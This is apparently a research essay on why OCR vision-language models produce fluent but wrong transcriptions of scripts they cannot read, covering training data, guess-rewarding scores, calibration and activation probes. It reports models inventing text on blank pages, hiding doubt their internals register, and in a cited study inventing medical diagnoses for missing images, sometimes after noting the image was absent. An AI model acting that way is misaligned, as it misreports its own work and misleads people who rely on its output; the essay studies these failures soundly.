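Almost all this evidence comes from writing that the models could already read, at least in part: Latin, Greek, Arabic, Chinese and Korean text, and ordinary digits. Applying it to Khmer or N'Ko is an inference. The definition of image gain helps to show what the inference involves. Rearranged, it becomes

p(t | image, prompt) = p(t | prompt) × exp(gain(t)).

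When a model can read a letter, the image raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of the others. Suppose instead that the model can't tell a script's letters apart, so the image changes the probability of every token by the same factor. That factor must be 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The model's output then follows its language prior exactly.

In that case the prior wouldn't be overriding anything, because a model that has never learned Khmer letters has no correct reading to override. The models in *DiploMat* could usually identify the digit that they later changed. An instruction to copy exactly what is on the page may help with that kind of error, but it can't give a model knowledge of letters it never learned.

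The image still has some influence. In GlotOCR Bench, models mostly wrote Han for Tangut and Arabic for Syriac, whereas a model that ignored the image would write the same script for every unfamiliar page when given the same instruction. The image may therefore influence which script a model starts to write, while the prior and the tokens already written determine most of the words. If so, the first tokens a model writes for an unfamiliar page should have a high image gain and the later ones a low gain.

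Kargaran and colleagues similarly suggest that OCR models rely on language-model training as much as on visual recognition. They found that accuracy broadly follows how much of a script was likely to be in a model's training data. But a script that is common in online text is also likely to appear in more training images, so the correlation can't separate knowledge of a language from practice at recognising its letters.

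## Why does the model guess instead of stopping?

A language prior helps explain which words a model writes when it can't read a page, but not why it guesses at all. At each step, the model could output the end token or begin a note such as "[illegible]". The examples and scores that developers use in training largely determine how likely it is to do either.

### What the training examples contain

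Developers first train an OCR model on images paired with target outputs. For an image x and a target y, training reduces the loss −log p(y | x), which raises the probability of the target. Suppose a fraction f of training pages of a certain kind have the target "[illegible]". A model that fits the data perfectly will write "[illegible]" for such pages with probability f. If f is zero, the model learns to give "[illegible]" almost no probability. The loss does not directly determine the output for a script that was absent from training, but every page of writing in the training data came with a transcription.

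Rules that sensibly remove faulty training data can also remove the few examples in which the right answer is "unreadable" or nothing at all. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers at Alibaba built a small OCR model, using two existing OCR systems, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5-Pro, to produce targets for real documents. Their software then skipped any block of text that was empty or contained only a placeholder for unreadable text. It also discarded pages with no usable text and artificial pages with empty targets.

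Targets produced by another model can also contain that model's guesses. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 never wrote Hebrew script for the Hebrew texts in GlotOCR Bench, so it would probably give a Hebrew page a target in some other script. OvisOCR2's developers compared random samples from each set of documents with the original images. They dropped sets with frequent errors but kept those with occasional minor ones. A few pages in a rare script could pass this check and then train the new model to produce cross-script hallucinations.

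Artificial pages can encourage guessing even when their targets are accurate. In *HunyuanOCR Technical Report*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of more than 200 million image–text pairs in over 130 languages, but mention no pages labelled as unreadable. One of their programs adds blur, noise and shadows to images, presumably without changing the target, which teaches the model to read poor scans. But if the damage destroys a letter that is still in the target, the model can match the target only by guessing the letter from context.

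### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both main stages of training lead language models to guess. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. The researchers compare generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They consider a test in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to classify them. They prove that

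err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model generates an error, err_class is how often the classification is wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid answers and plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. The result also extends to answers that depend on a prompt.

A page has one correct transcription, or a few, and a vast number of plausible wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is close to zero. If a model can't distinguish right transcriptions from wrong ones, err_class is close to one half, and a well-calibrated model must then make errors nearly all the time. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training data poorly. The result applies less directly to a script absent from training, because a model that is well calibrated on its training data may be poorly calibrated on new kinds of input.

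The second stage adjusts the model to give better answers, but the way those answers are scored can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose the version of a model that scores best will therefore tend to favour one that guesses.

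The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay at any confidence above two-thirds.

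| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | abstain |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | answer |

Some evidence suggests that such incentives change what models do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers on text questions without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

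### The same incentive in transcription

Acc@5 works like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because an empty output and a badly wrong one both count as failures. The character error rate (CER) favours guessing even more, because it gives partial credit. An empty output has a CER of 1, and the benchmark caps the rate at 1, so a guess can never score worse than an empty output. Without the cap, only a guess longer than the true text could score worse, because the number of edits between two texts never exceeds the length of the longer one.

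A guess can also score better than an empty output even if every letter is wrong. Suppose a line has 50 characters, including eight spaces and a comma, and the model writes 50 characters in the wrong script with the spaces and comma in the right places. If the score counts spaces, the output needs 41 edits and has a CER of 82%, compared with 100% for an empty output.

A benchmark's metric affects training directly only if developers use something similar as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Several OCR developers do this. HunyuanOCR's reward for documents is based on normalised edit distance, which is usually the number of edits between two texts divided by the length of the longer one. OvisOCR2's reward for text is 1 minus this distance, and the model in *Diffusion Drafts, AR Verifies* (2026) has the same reward for plain text. With this reward,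 an empty output for a page of text earns 0, the lowest possible score.

*olmOCR 2* (2025) uses pass-or-fail tests as its reward, and *LightOnOCR* (2026) adds further rewards to these tests. If a test checks whether a particular sentence appears in the output, an empty output and a wrong sentence both fail.

HunyuanOCR, OvisOCR2 and LightOnOCR-2 all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to learn from their rewards. The model transcribes the same page several times, and training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose one output is empty and gets a reward of 0, while three guesses get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so training discourages the empty output most strongly, even though none of the guesses is good.

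But few pages in unfamiliar scripts may reach reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues removed examples that the model could not solve, and OvisOCR2's developers prioritized pages where the model sometimes did much better than its average. Reinforcement learning may therefore do little to reward guesses on unreadable pages directly. Instead, it trains the model on pages where writing something is nearly always right, and the model may keep doing so when it can't read the page. If so, a penalty for wrong answers would have little effect unless developers also put some unreadable pages back into the training data.

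Another feature of OvisOCR2's training could make abstention hard to learn. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to a larger model, then trained the small one to match that model's token probabilities. At each position, they compared only the tokens to which the small model already gave the highest probabilities. If the first token of "[illegible]" was not among them, the small model could not learn to write it directly from the larger model, even if the larger model would have written it.

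HunyuanOCR, olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2 all had empty-output rates below 1% in GlotOCR Bench, as we would expect if the scoring argument is right. This is weak evidence, because most of the other models also rarely returned empty outputs. To isolate the effect of the reward, developers would need to compare versions of one model that differed only in how their training rewarded empty outputs.

### Why does dots.ocr return nothing so often?

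dots.ocr returned nothing for 42.1% of the benchmark's texts, and its technical report doesn't explain why. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *dots.ocr*, don't discuss blank pages, unreadable text or empty targets. They describe training on examples but no reinforcement learning, so the model may have had no reward that discouraged empty outputs. That would remove one pressure to guess, but it wouldn't give the model a reason to stop.

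One possible reason is that dots.ocr learned to find blocks of text as well as to read them. Its output for a document is a list

S = [(B₁, c₁, t₁), …, (B_K, c_K, t_K)],

where B is the position of a block, c is its category, such as title or figure, and t is its text. If the model doesn't recognise unfamiliar writing as text, it may find no blocks, so that K is zero and the list is empty. It might also mistake the writing for a figure. GlotOCR Bench asked for a plain transcription instead of a list, but the model may still have relied on what it had learned about finding text. Researchers could test this idea by asking dots.ocr to mark the blocks on the images for which it returned nothing.

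The final stage of training may also have contributed. Li and colleagues ran the model on varied documents and used another VLM to look for errors, including invented text. This second VLM checked suspected inventions by examining masked or cropped parts of the page. People then corrected the confirmed errors, producing more than 15,000 training examples. Some corrections may have deleted invented text, which would have taught the model to write less.

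The researchers also trained a version without these corrections. Its edit distance, averaged over several parts of the task, rose from 0.125 to 0.136 on English documents and from 0.160 to 0.183 on Chinese ones. Its score for finding blocks fell from 0.849 to 0.788. The corrections therefore helped the model detect where there was something to read. But the researchers didn't measure empty outputs or test this version on unfamiliar scripts, so the link to the 42.1% remains a guess.

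Kargaran and colleagues offer the opposite explanation for DeepSeek-OCR-2, which produced more artifacts than any other model. They suggest that this fits with training a model to always produce output, even for a blank image, but they did not examine its training data.

### What models write on a blank page

A blank page has no letters to misread, so any text a model outputs for it is invented. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) reports that OvisOCR2, given a blank page from an 1881 Russian journal of entomology, repeated "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, the last one cut off when the model reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the same sentence once for a blank page and then stopped.

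People often use this sentence to display fonts because it contains every letter of the English alphabet. It may therefore be common in artificial training images, or in the training data of the general-purpose models that developers adapt for OCR. Nothing in the Russian journal or on the blank page would prompt a model to write it, so it looks like a default output for when the image provides no guidance.

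OvisOCR2's data rules discarded pages without text, which may help explain why the model guesses instead of stopping. Its reward formula also has no defined value for a blank page. The formula adds the scores for text, tables and mathematical formulas, then divides by the number of these elements present in the target. A blank page has none, so the result is 0 / 0. The developers would have needed a special rule to reward the model for leaving such a page empty, and their report doesn't describe one.

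The repetition is partly a separate problem. van Strien reports that 19 of 26 models got stuck in a loop on at least one of 2,165 book pages, most of which were not blank. Some rewards discourage looping. Lyu and colleagues gave no reward to outputs that exceeded a maximum length, and *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes the next version of the model, adds a component that detects overlong and repetitive text. But neither measure would penalise a model for writing the stock sentence once, and one invented sentence is harder for a person to notice than 1,490 copies.

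These few examples don't show how often models invent text on blank pages. Such pages would be easy to include in training, because the correct output is obvious. But this might not help much with unfamiliar scripts, since a model could learn to recognise blank paper without learning to recognise writing it can't read.

### When is a guess useful?

One objection to penalising guesses is that a partly correct transcription can save time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their argument ignores differences in the severity of errors, which vary widely in transcription. A page of 1,000 characters with a character error rate of 5% needs about 50 corrections, which is far less work than typing the page. Uncorrected text can also be good enough to search. If one character in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, an eight-letter name has a 43% chance of being transcribed correctly.

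The benefit mostly disappears when the model can't read the script. The fourteen models in GlotOCR Bench had average CERs between 79.0% and 92.0% on low-tier scripts. At 85%, a page of 1,000 characters needs about 850 corrections, and finding the correct characters among the wrong ones would probably take longer than transcribing the page from scratch. A consistent transliteration would be an exception, because a program could convert it back to the original script.

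The value of a guess also depends on who receives it. Suppose that a correct transcription has a benefit b and that a wrong one does harm h. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, or

p > h / (b + h).

The right-hand side has the same role as the confidence threshold t. If a wrong transcription does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms in this way, but that those harms vary too much between uses for a general benchmark to measure.

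An archivist who reads Khmer may lose only a minute discovering that a bad Khmer transcription is useless, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right may be worth seeing. If a library adds thousands of unchecked transcriptions to a public catalogue, the harm is greater, because readers may rely on the text and searches will miss what the pages contain. For a script that the model has never learned, the probability of a correct guess is close to zero, so almost any harm makes an empty output the better choice.

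## Does the model have any internal sign that it cannot read the page?

To leave blank only the pages it can't read, a model needs something in its calculations that differs between those pages and the ones it can read. Researchers look for such a difference in the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, in its activations, and in the confidence it states when asked. These measures can disagree. For example, a model may state 90% confidence in every answer while its token probabilities are lower for wrong answers. Its activations may also separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones while its text expresses no doubt.

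GlotOCR Bench recorded none of the three, and nobody appears to have published measurements of them on unfamiliar scripts. The evidence comes from damaged photographs, signs and documents, simulated videos, and text questions, so applying it to a page of N'Ko is an inference.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a formula equivalent to

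ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, |B| is the number of answers in bin B, acc(B) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B) is their average confidence.

As an invented example, suppose that a model transcribes 100 words and that its confidence scores fall into two bins.

| Words in bin | Average confidence | Correct words | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
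| 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 40 | 65% | 18 | 45% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. The model in the example got 72 of the 100 words right. If it had given every word a confidence of 72%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped find the 28 wrong words. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The model in the table scores about 0.77, and the one with constant confidence would score 0.5.

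When a model can't read a script at all, every answer is wrong, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. A useful test therefore has to include both readable and unreadable pages.

### Why wrong text can have high token probabilities

Once a model has begun a familiar word, the rest of the word is easy to predict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model shown a Gujarati page starts to write a Hindi word of five tokens. It gives the first token a probability of 30%, because several others seem about as likely, and each of the next four 98%. The average token probability is 84%, but the probability of the whole word is only 0.3 × 0.98⁴, or 28%.

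Researchers average the token probabilities because their product falls as the text gets longer, even when the text is right. Fifty correct tokens at 98% each have a product of only 36%. But the average mostly reflects the easy tokens, whose high probabilities may not depend on the page at all. The probability of the first token of each word, or of the least likely token in a line, may be a better sign that the model is misreading.

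Image gain could in principle identify confident tokens that the model produced without relying on the page. But in the Greek tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, wrong words had low gains in olmOCR-2 and higher gains in Qwen3-VL-8B, so a filter that flagged low-gain words would work better for olmOCR-2.

A similar effect may occur when a model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning made VLMs' token probabilities less well calibrated in most of its tests. InternVL3-9B's ECE, for example, rose from 0.047 to 0.200 on a set of visual mathematics questions. A plausible reason is that the written reasoning makes the final answer easy to predict even when the reasoning is wrong, much as the start of a word makes its ending easy to predict.

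### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

A model's calibration usually gets worse when its inputs differ from its training data. Ovadia and colleagues showed this with several kinds of classifier, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When they showed these networks Not-MNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in many typefaces, most of the methods they tested gave confident answers. This resembles the unfamiliar-script problem on a small scale, except that the networks had only ten digits to choose from, whereas a VLM can in principle write that it cannot read the page.

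They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. The table gives the ECE across all the distorted versions.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

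Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a network's probabilities by a constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. It worked well for mild distortions, but its calibration error (ECE) rose sharply for strong ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave better calibration under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size.

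Recent VLMs can be badly calibrated even on ordinary photographs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token probabilities averaged 0.999 on 2,000 questions about everyday images, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, so the expected calibration error was the gap between those two figures, about 0.44. The paper notes that very short answers may have inflated the probabilities. A transcribed page has many more tokens, so its average probability may differ.

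*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared token probability with stated confidence on the same answers. Two small models chose one of four names for the dish in each of 100 photographs, first on clean images and then on images with six kinds of damage at three strengths. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-2B, with the number of errors calculated from the accuracy.

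| Images | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Low resolution | 92% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks like a much better signal in every row but the last. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because an AUROC based on one wrong answer means very little. Ferdous singles out four conditions as statistically robust, but clean images and at least two of the others had only one error each. The rows with seven to 13 errors are more convincing, and token probability does better in all of them.

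Severe low light is the closest of these conditions to an unfamiliar script, because the model could hardly read the image. Its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its average stated confidence was still 87%, and its token probabilities fell by less than six points. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. The second model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 97% to 42% and token probabilities that detected errors barely better than chance.

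Temperature scaling made this failure worse. A setting that Ferdous fitted to clean images cut the ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. The setting increased the model's already high confidence, which helped on clean images, where the model was right 99% of the time, but hurt in severe low light, where it was right 22% of the time. A developer who calibrated an OCR model on English pages could likewise make it more overconfident on Khmer.

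The comparison between dark images and unfamiliar scripts is limited because darkness removes detail from the image, while a page in an unfamiliar script can be perfectly sharp. A model might therefore have a useful internal sign of one problem but not the other.

### What stated confidence depends on

A model generates its stated confidence score as text, so the score depends on what the model learned to write in such places. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 of Ferdous's conditions, though the wording of the prompt may have contributed. *VL-Calibration* (2026) separates a model's confidence in what it saw from its confidence in its reasoning. Before any special training, Qwen3-VL-4B gave high visual confidence whether or not it had read the image correctly.

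Better calibration scores don't guarantee that a model's stated confidence reflects what it saw. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written analysis that came before the confidence score and measured how much the distribution of scores changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the distribution for visual confidence barely moved in 64–73% of cases. In a version trained for better calibration, it barely moved in 70–79%, so that version's confidence was slightly less sensitive to its own analysis.

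Ordinary language training may not teach a model to express doubt in the right places either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small text models on real and invented history. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, was 2.5 times as high for invented history as for real history. But in separate tests, the model did not use phrases such as "not sure" more often for questions outside its training data. A model trained on Classical Chinese used such phrases in 3.5% of its answers to those questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. The paper concludes that these phrases follow the style of the training text and not the model's state. If so, a model trained mostly on clean transcriptions would be unlikely to express doubt about a page.

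### Signals in the activations

To find out what a model's activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts something about the page or the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

In the study closest to OCR, *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong answers about text in documents, charts, photographs and videos. They trained a separate probe on each layer's activations and used a vote of the best five to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. They scored each method by how often it made the right choice, either keeping a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

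For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using token probability to accept or reject answers was correct 66.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.6% for agreement between several answers to the same question and 60.4% for the model's own rating of its answer from 1 to 5. The probes improved on the best existing method by 7.6% across the study. The model's ratings were almost useless on the videos, where they scored 63.5%. The paper's figures imply that the model was wrong about 63% of the time on the videos, so rejecting every answer would have scored about the same.

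The best signals came from the middle layers. This may be why token probabilities, which come from the last layer, miss some errors that the probes catch. Yao and colleagues also report that the probes worked on artificial datasets that simulated several causes of low confidence. But they did not test unfamiliar scripts, and a probe trained on blurred or tiny letters might fail to flag a sharp page of Ol Chiki.

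### When the signal does not change the answer

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found a large gap between what VLMs' activations contain and what the models write. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of cases based on simulated physics videos. In each pair, one question has a definite answer and the other does not, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic motion ends, or the question itself is faulty. A good model should answer the first and abstain on the second. The benchmark's score is

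PECS = Acc × max(0, AbsRec − FalseAbs),

where Acc is accuracy on the answerable cases, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable cases on which the model abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable cases on which it abstains wrongly. A model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never does.

Under an ordinary prompt, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.292, and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.018. Models abstained more often when prompted to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstentions rose from 30% to 83% of unanswerable cases, while its wrong abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also in GlotOCR Bench, improved much less, from 28% to 39%, and its wrong abstentions rose from 1.1% to 8.9%.

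The researchers then trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. A probe might succeed just by detecting a wall, so they trained it on one kind of problem and tested it on another. One probe trained on hidden outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on faulty questions about videos with no wall. Other combinations did worse, down to 0.57, and all these scores are slightly too high because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer. But average scores hardly changed when they used only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, so the signal was present even when the model's text showed no sign of it.

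To test whether this signal could affect the output, Pramono and colleagues took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable cases and added it to the activations for answerable ones. Abstentions rose from 11% to 54% with the prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt blocked part of the effect in a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, and none of it in a third, LLaVA-Video-7B. GlotOCR Bench's instruction to add no commentary might similarly keep an internal sign of trouble from affecting some models' output.

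Models were also about four times as likely to abstain when the question was faulty as when visual evidence was missing. That is discouraging for OCR, because the request to transcribe a page is valid and the difficulty is entirely in the image.

Text-only models show a similar gap. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) gave Pythia models sentences to complete, such as one about where a person was born. Some sentences named real people or companies, and others used invented names that rarely occurred in the training data. In models with more than two billion parameters, probes separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The models still tended to complete the sentence with a specific place. Larger models gave higher probability to wrong specific answers than to vague but correct ones such as "a region in his country".

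The probe may have detected how rare a name was rather than whether the model had the fact in question. Rarity alone would still be a useful warning for OCR. The Pythia models also weren't trained as assistants, so they hadn't been taught to be cautious when something was unfamiliar. But training doesn't necessarily make a model abstain when it detects a problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that, even after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Thinking detected missing information in 77.8% of incomplete questions but abstained on only 63.6%.

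### How familiarity can switch off a refusal

Interpretability research at Anthropic in 2025 suggests one way a model can fail to abstain. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled text questions by studying features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features, active by default whenever a user asked something, led the model to reply that it could not answer. Features for familiar people and topics suppressed this group.

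When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, and it said "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default stayed active and the model said it could not find a record of him. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin too.

The same mechanism can cause errors when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. The researchers needed strong interventions to get these effects, so the features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

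This work concerned text questions, so applying it to OCR is speculative. A page of Gujarati may seem familiar even to a model that cannot read it, because the page has neat lines of print and letters that resemble Devanagari. If this general familiarity with printed text suppressed a default refusal, the model would start to transcribe the page anyway. The researchers attribute the default refusal to training as an assistant, so specialised OCR models may not have one.

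### The experiment that is missing

The many empty outputs from dots.ocr are indirect evidence that an OCR model can have an internal sign that it can't read a page. The model hardly ever returned nothing for Latin text, so its calculations must differ somehow between Latin and many of the scripts it can't read, even if only because it doesn't recognise their letters as writing.

Kargaran and colleagues have released their images and correct transcriptions, so other researchers could test open-weight models directly for an internal sign of misreading. For each image, they would record the probability of every token, the image gain, the activations at each layer, and the model's confidence rating after transcribing. They would run the test once with the benchmark's instruction and once with an instruction that allows the model to write "[illegible]". Including blank pages and blurred Latin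 pages would show whether any signal is specific to unfamiliar writing or appears whenever reading is hard.

The main danger is that a probe could learn to recognise particular scripts. If the model misread the Khmer pages in the training data, for example, the probe could score well by recognising Khmer. Researchers should therefore train the probe on some scripts and test it on others. They should also compare models with different abilities, such as dots.ocr, which reads Gujarati well, and GLM-OCR, which can't read it. If Gujarati is left out of training, a probe that detects unreadability should flag Gujarati pages in GLM-OCR but not in dots.ocr. A probe that only detects unusual scripts would probably flag them in both.

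Misreadings in the correct script, such as olmOCR-2's transcriptions of Telugu and Georgian, would be a harder test for a probe. A signal based on whether the script looks familiar might miss them. To catch them, the probe would have to detect that the model can't tell individual letters apart.

If a probe passed these tests, researchers could add the activation pattern it detects while dots.ocr reads a readable page, and see whether the model starts writing "[illegible]". They could also remove the pattern while the model reads an unreadable page, and see whether it starts inventing text.

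If the probability of the first few tokens were enough to distinguish pages the model can read from pages it can't, a library could set a threshold without further training. If only the activations distinguished them, the library would need a probe and access to the model's internals, which providers of proprietary models rarely offer. If neither did, the library would have to detect unreadable pages by some means outside the model.

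## Is a fluent wrong transcription dishonest?

A transcription implies that its words are the ones written on the page. If a model transcribes a page of Khmer as a sentence in Hindi, that is false. Whether the transcription is also dishonest depends on how the model came to write it. The table lists four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What must be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The model has no usable sign that the text is wrong | Its probabilities, activations and stated confidence are the same for pages it can and can't read |
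| Failure to disclose | It has such a sign, and the output leaves it out | It reports the problem when asked, but not when transcribing |
| Indifference to truth | It writes just as readily whether or not it can read the page | It fills unreadable pages as often as readable ones |
| Lie | It treats the text as false and writes it in order to mislead | Its behaviour serves a consistent aim of deceiving the reader |

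The first and third verdicts overlap. A model with no internal sign that it is failing can't adjust its output to whether it is right, so it will also look indifferent to the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such indifference as the essence of bullshit, but he had in mind people who could have cared about the facts and didn't. The criticism fits a model only if it could have told a right transcription from a wrong one. Otherwise, it applies better to developers whose training never rewarded the model for learning the difference.

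### Does the model mean to mislead?

No result on unfamiliar scripts suggests that the models aim to deceive anyone, and the training of specialised OCR models does little to encourage deception. The rewards for HunyuanOCR and OvisOCR2 compare the output with the true text, so convincing a reader who can't check the transcription earns no reward.

The case is less clear for general-purpose assistants, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their replies. A rater who can't read Khmer might prefer a fluent page to a blank one, and a model could learn from this to write text that looks right. This is a conjecture, and even if it is correct, learning to write what raters prefer is not the same as intending to deceive them.

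In Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's test, some models reported a handwritten digit correctly and then changed it in the equation. A model trying to hide the digit probably wouldn't have reported it first.

### Diagnoses that contradict their own reasoning

Failure to disclose is harder to rule out. Probes of models' internal states have found signs that a question is unanswerable even when the model answered it, though these tests used videos, not unfamiliar scripts. But if a brain scan revealed doubt that a person was unaware of, we would not accuse that person of hiding it. The accusation is more plausible when a model notes a problem in one part of its output and ignores it in another.

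Vohra (2026) found replies like this in *Hearsay*, a study at Carnegie Mellon University. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole, and to give a diagnosis. The prompt stated that it came with one image, but there was none. It included either no details about the patient or one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race. The main experiment ran every version of the prompt 100 times on each model, producing 11,700 replies. The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis, their confidence and their reasoning, but they could leave the diagnosis empty.

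*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's account of the research, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases and declined to give one in the rest. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and in about half of its replies when the prompt described the patient. Claude invented them for six of the combinations, and Gemini hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 therefore accounts for roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

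In one case, the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a mole but included no image. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies and marked the image as present in all 100. In 62 of the 94, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would receive a diagnosis with no warning.

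These 62 replies look like failures to disclose, at least to anyone who sees only the diagnosis, but the form may have contributed. Vohra lists the diagnosis before the reasoning. If Claude filled in the fields in that order, it named the disease before it wrote that there was no image, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that the model had a usable sign that the image was missing when it chose the diagnosis. The form also required switching off Claude's extended reasoning, so the model couldn't work through the problem first.

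When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined in all 100 replies. In a similar test, GPT-5.4 barely changed, naming its usual diagnosis in 65% of replies, up from 62%. If Claude consistently aimed to mislead patients, changing one noun probably would not stop it, so Claude's result is evidence against calling its diagnoses lies.

Researchers could look for the same kind of contradiction in OCR without examining a model's activations. They could show the model a page and ask only whether it can read the script, then ask for a transcription of the same page in a separate conversation. If the model reliably answered "no" for pages that it filled with invented text, it would be able to report a sign of failure that its transcriptions leave out.

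### Describing images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without supplying the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. GPT-5 judged the replies, including those from OpenAI's models.

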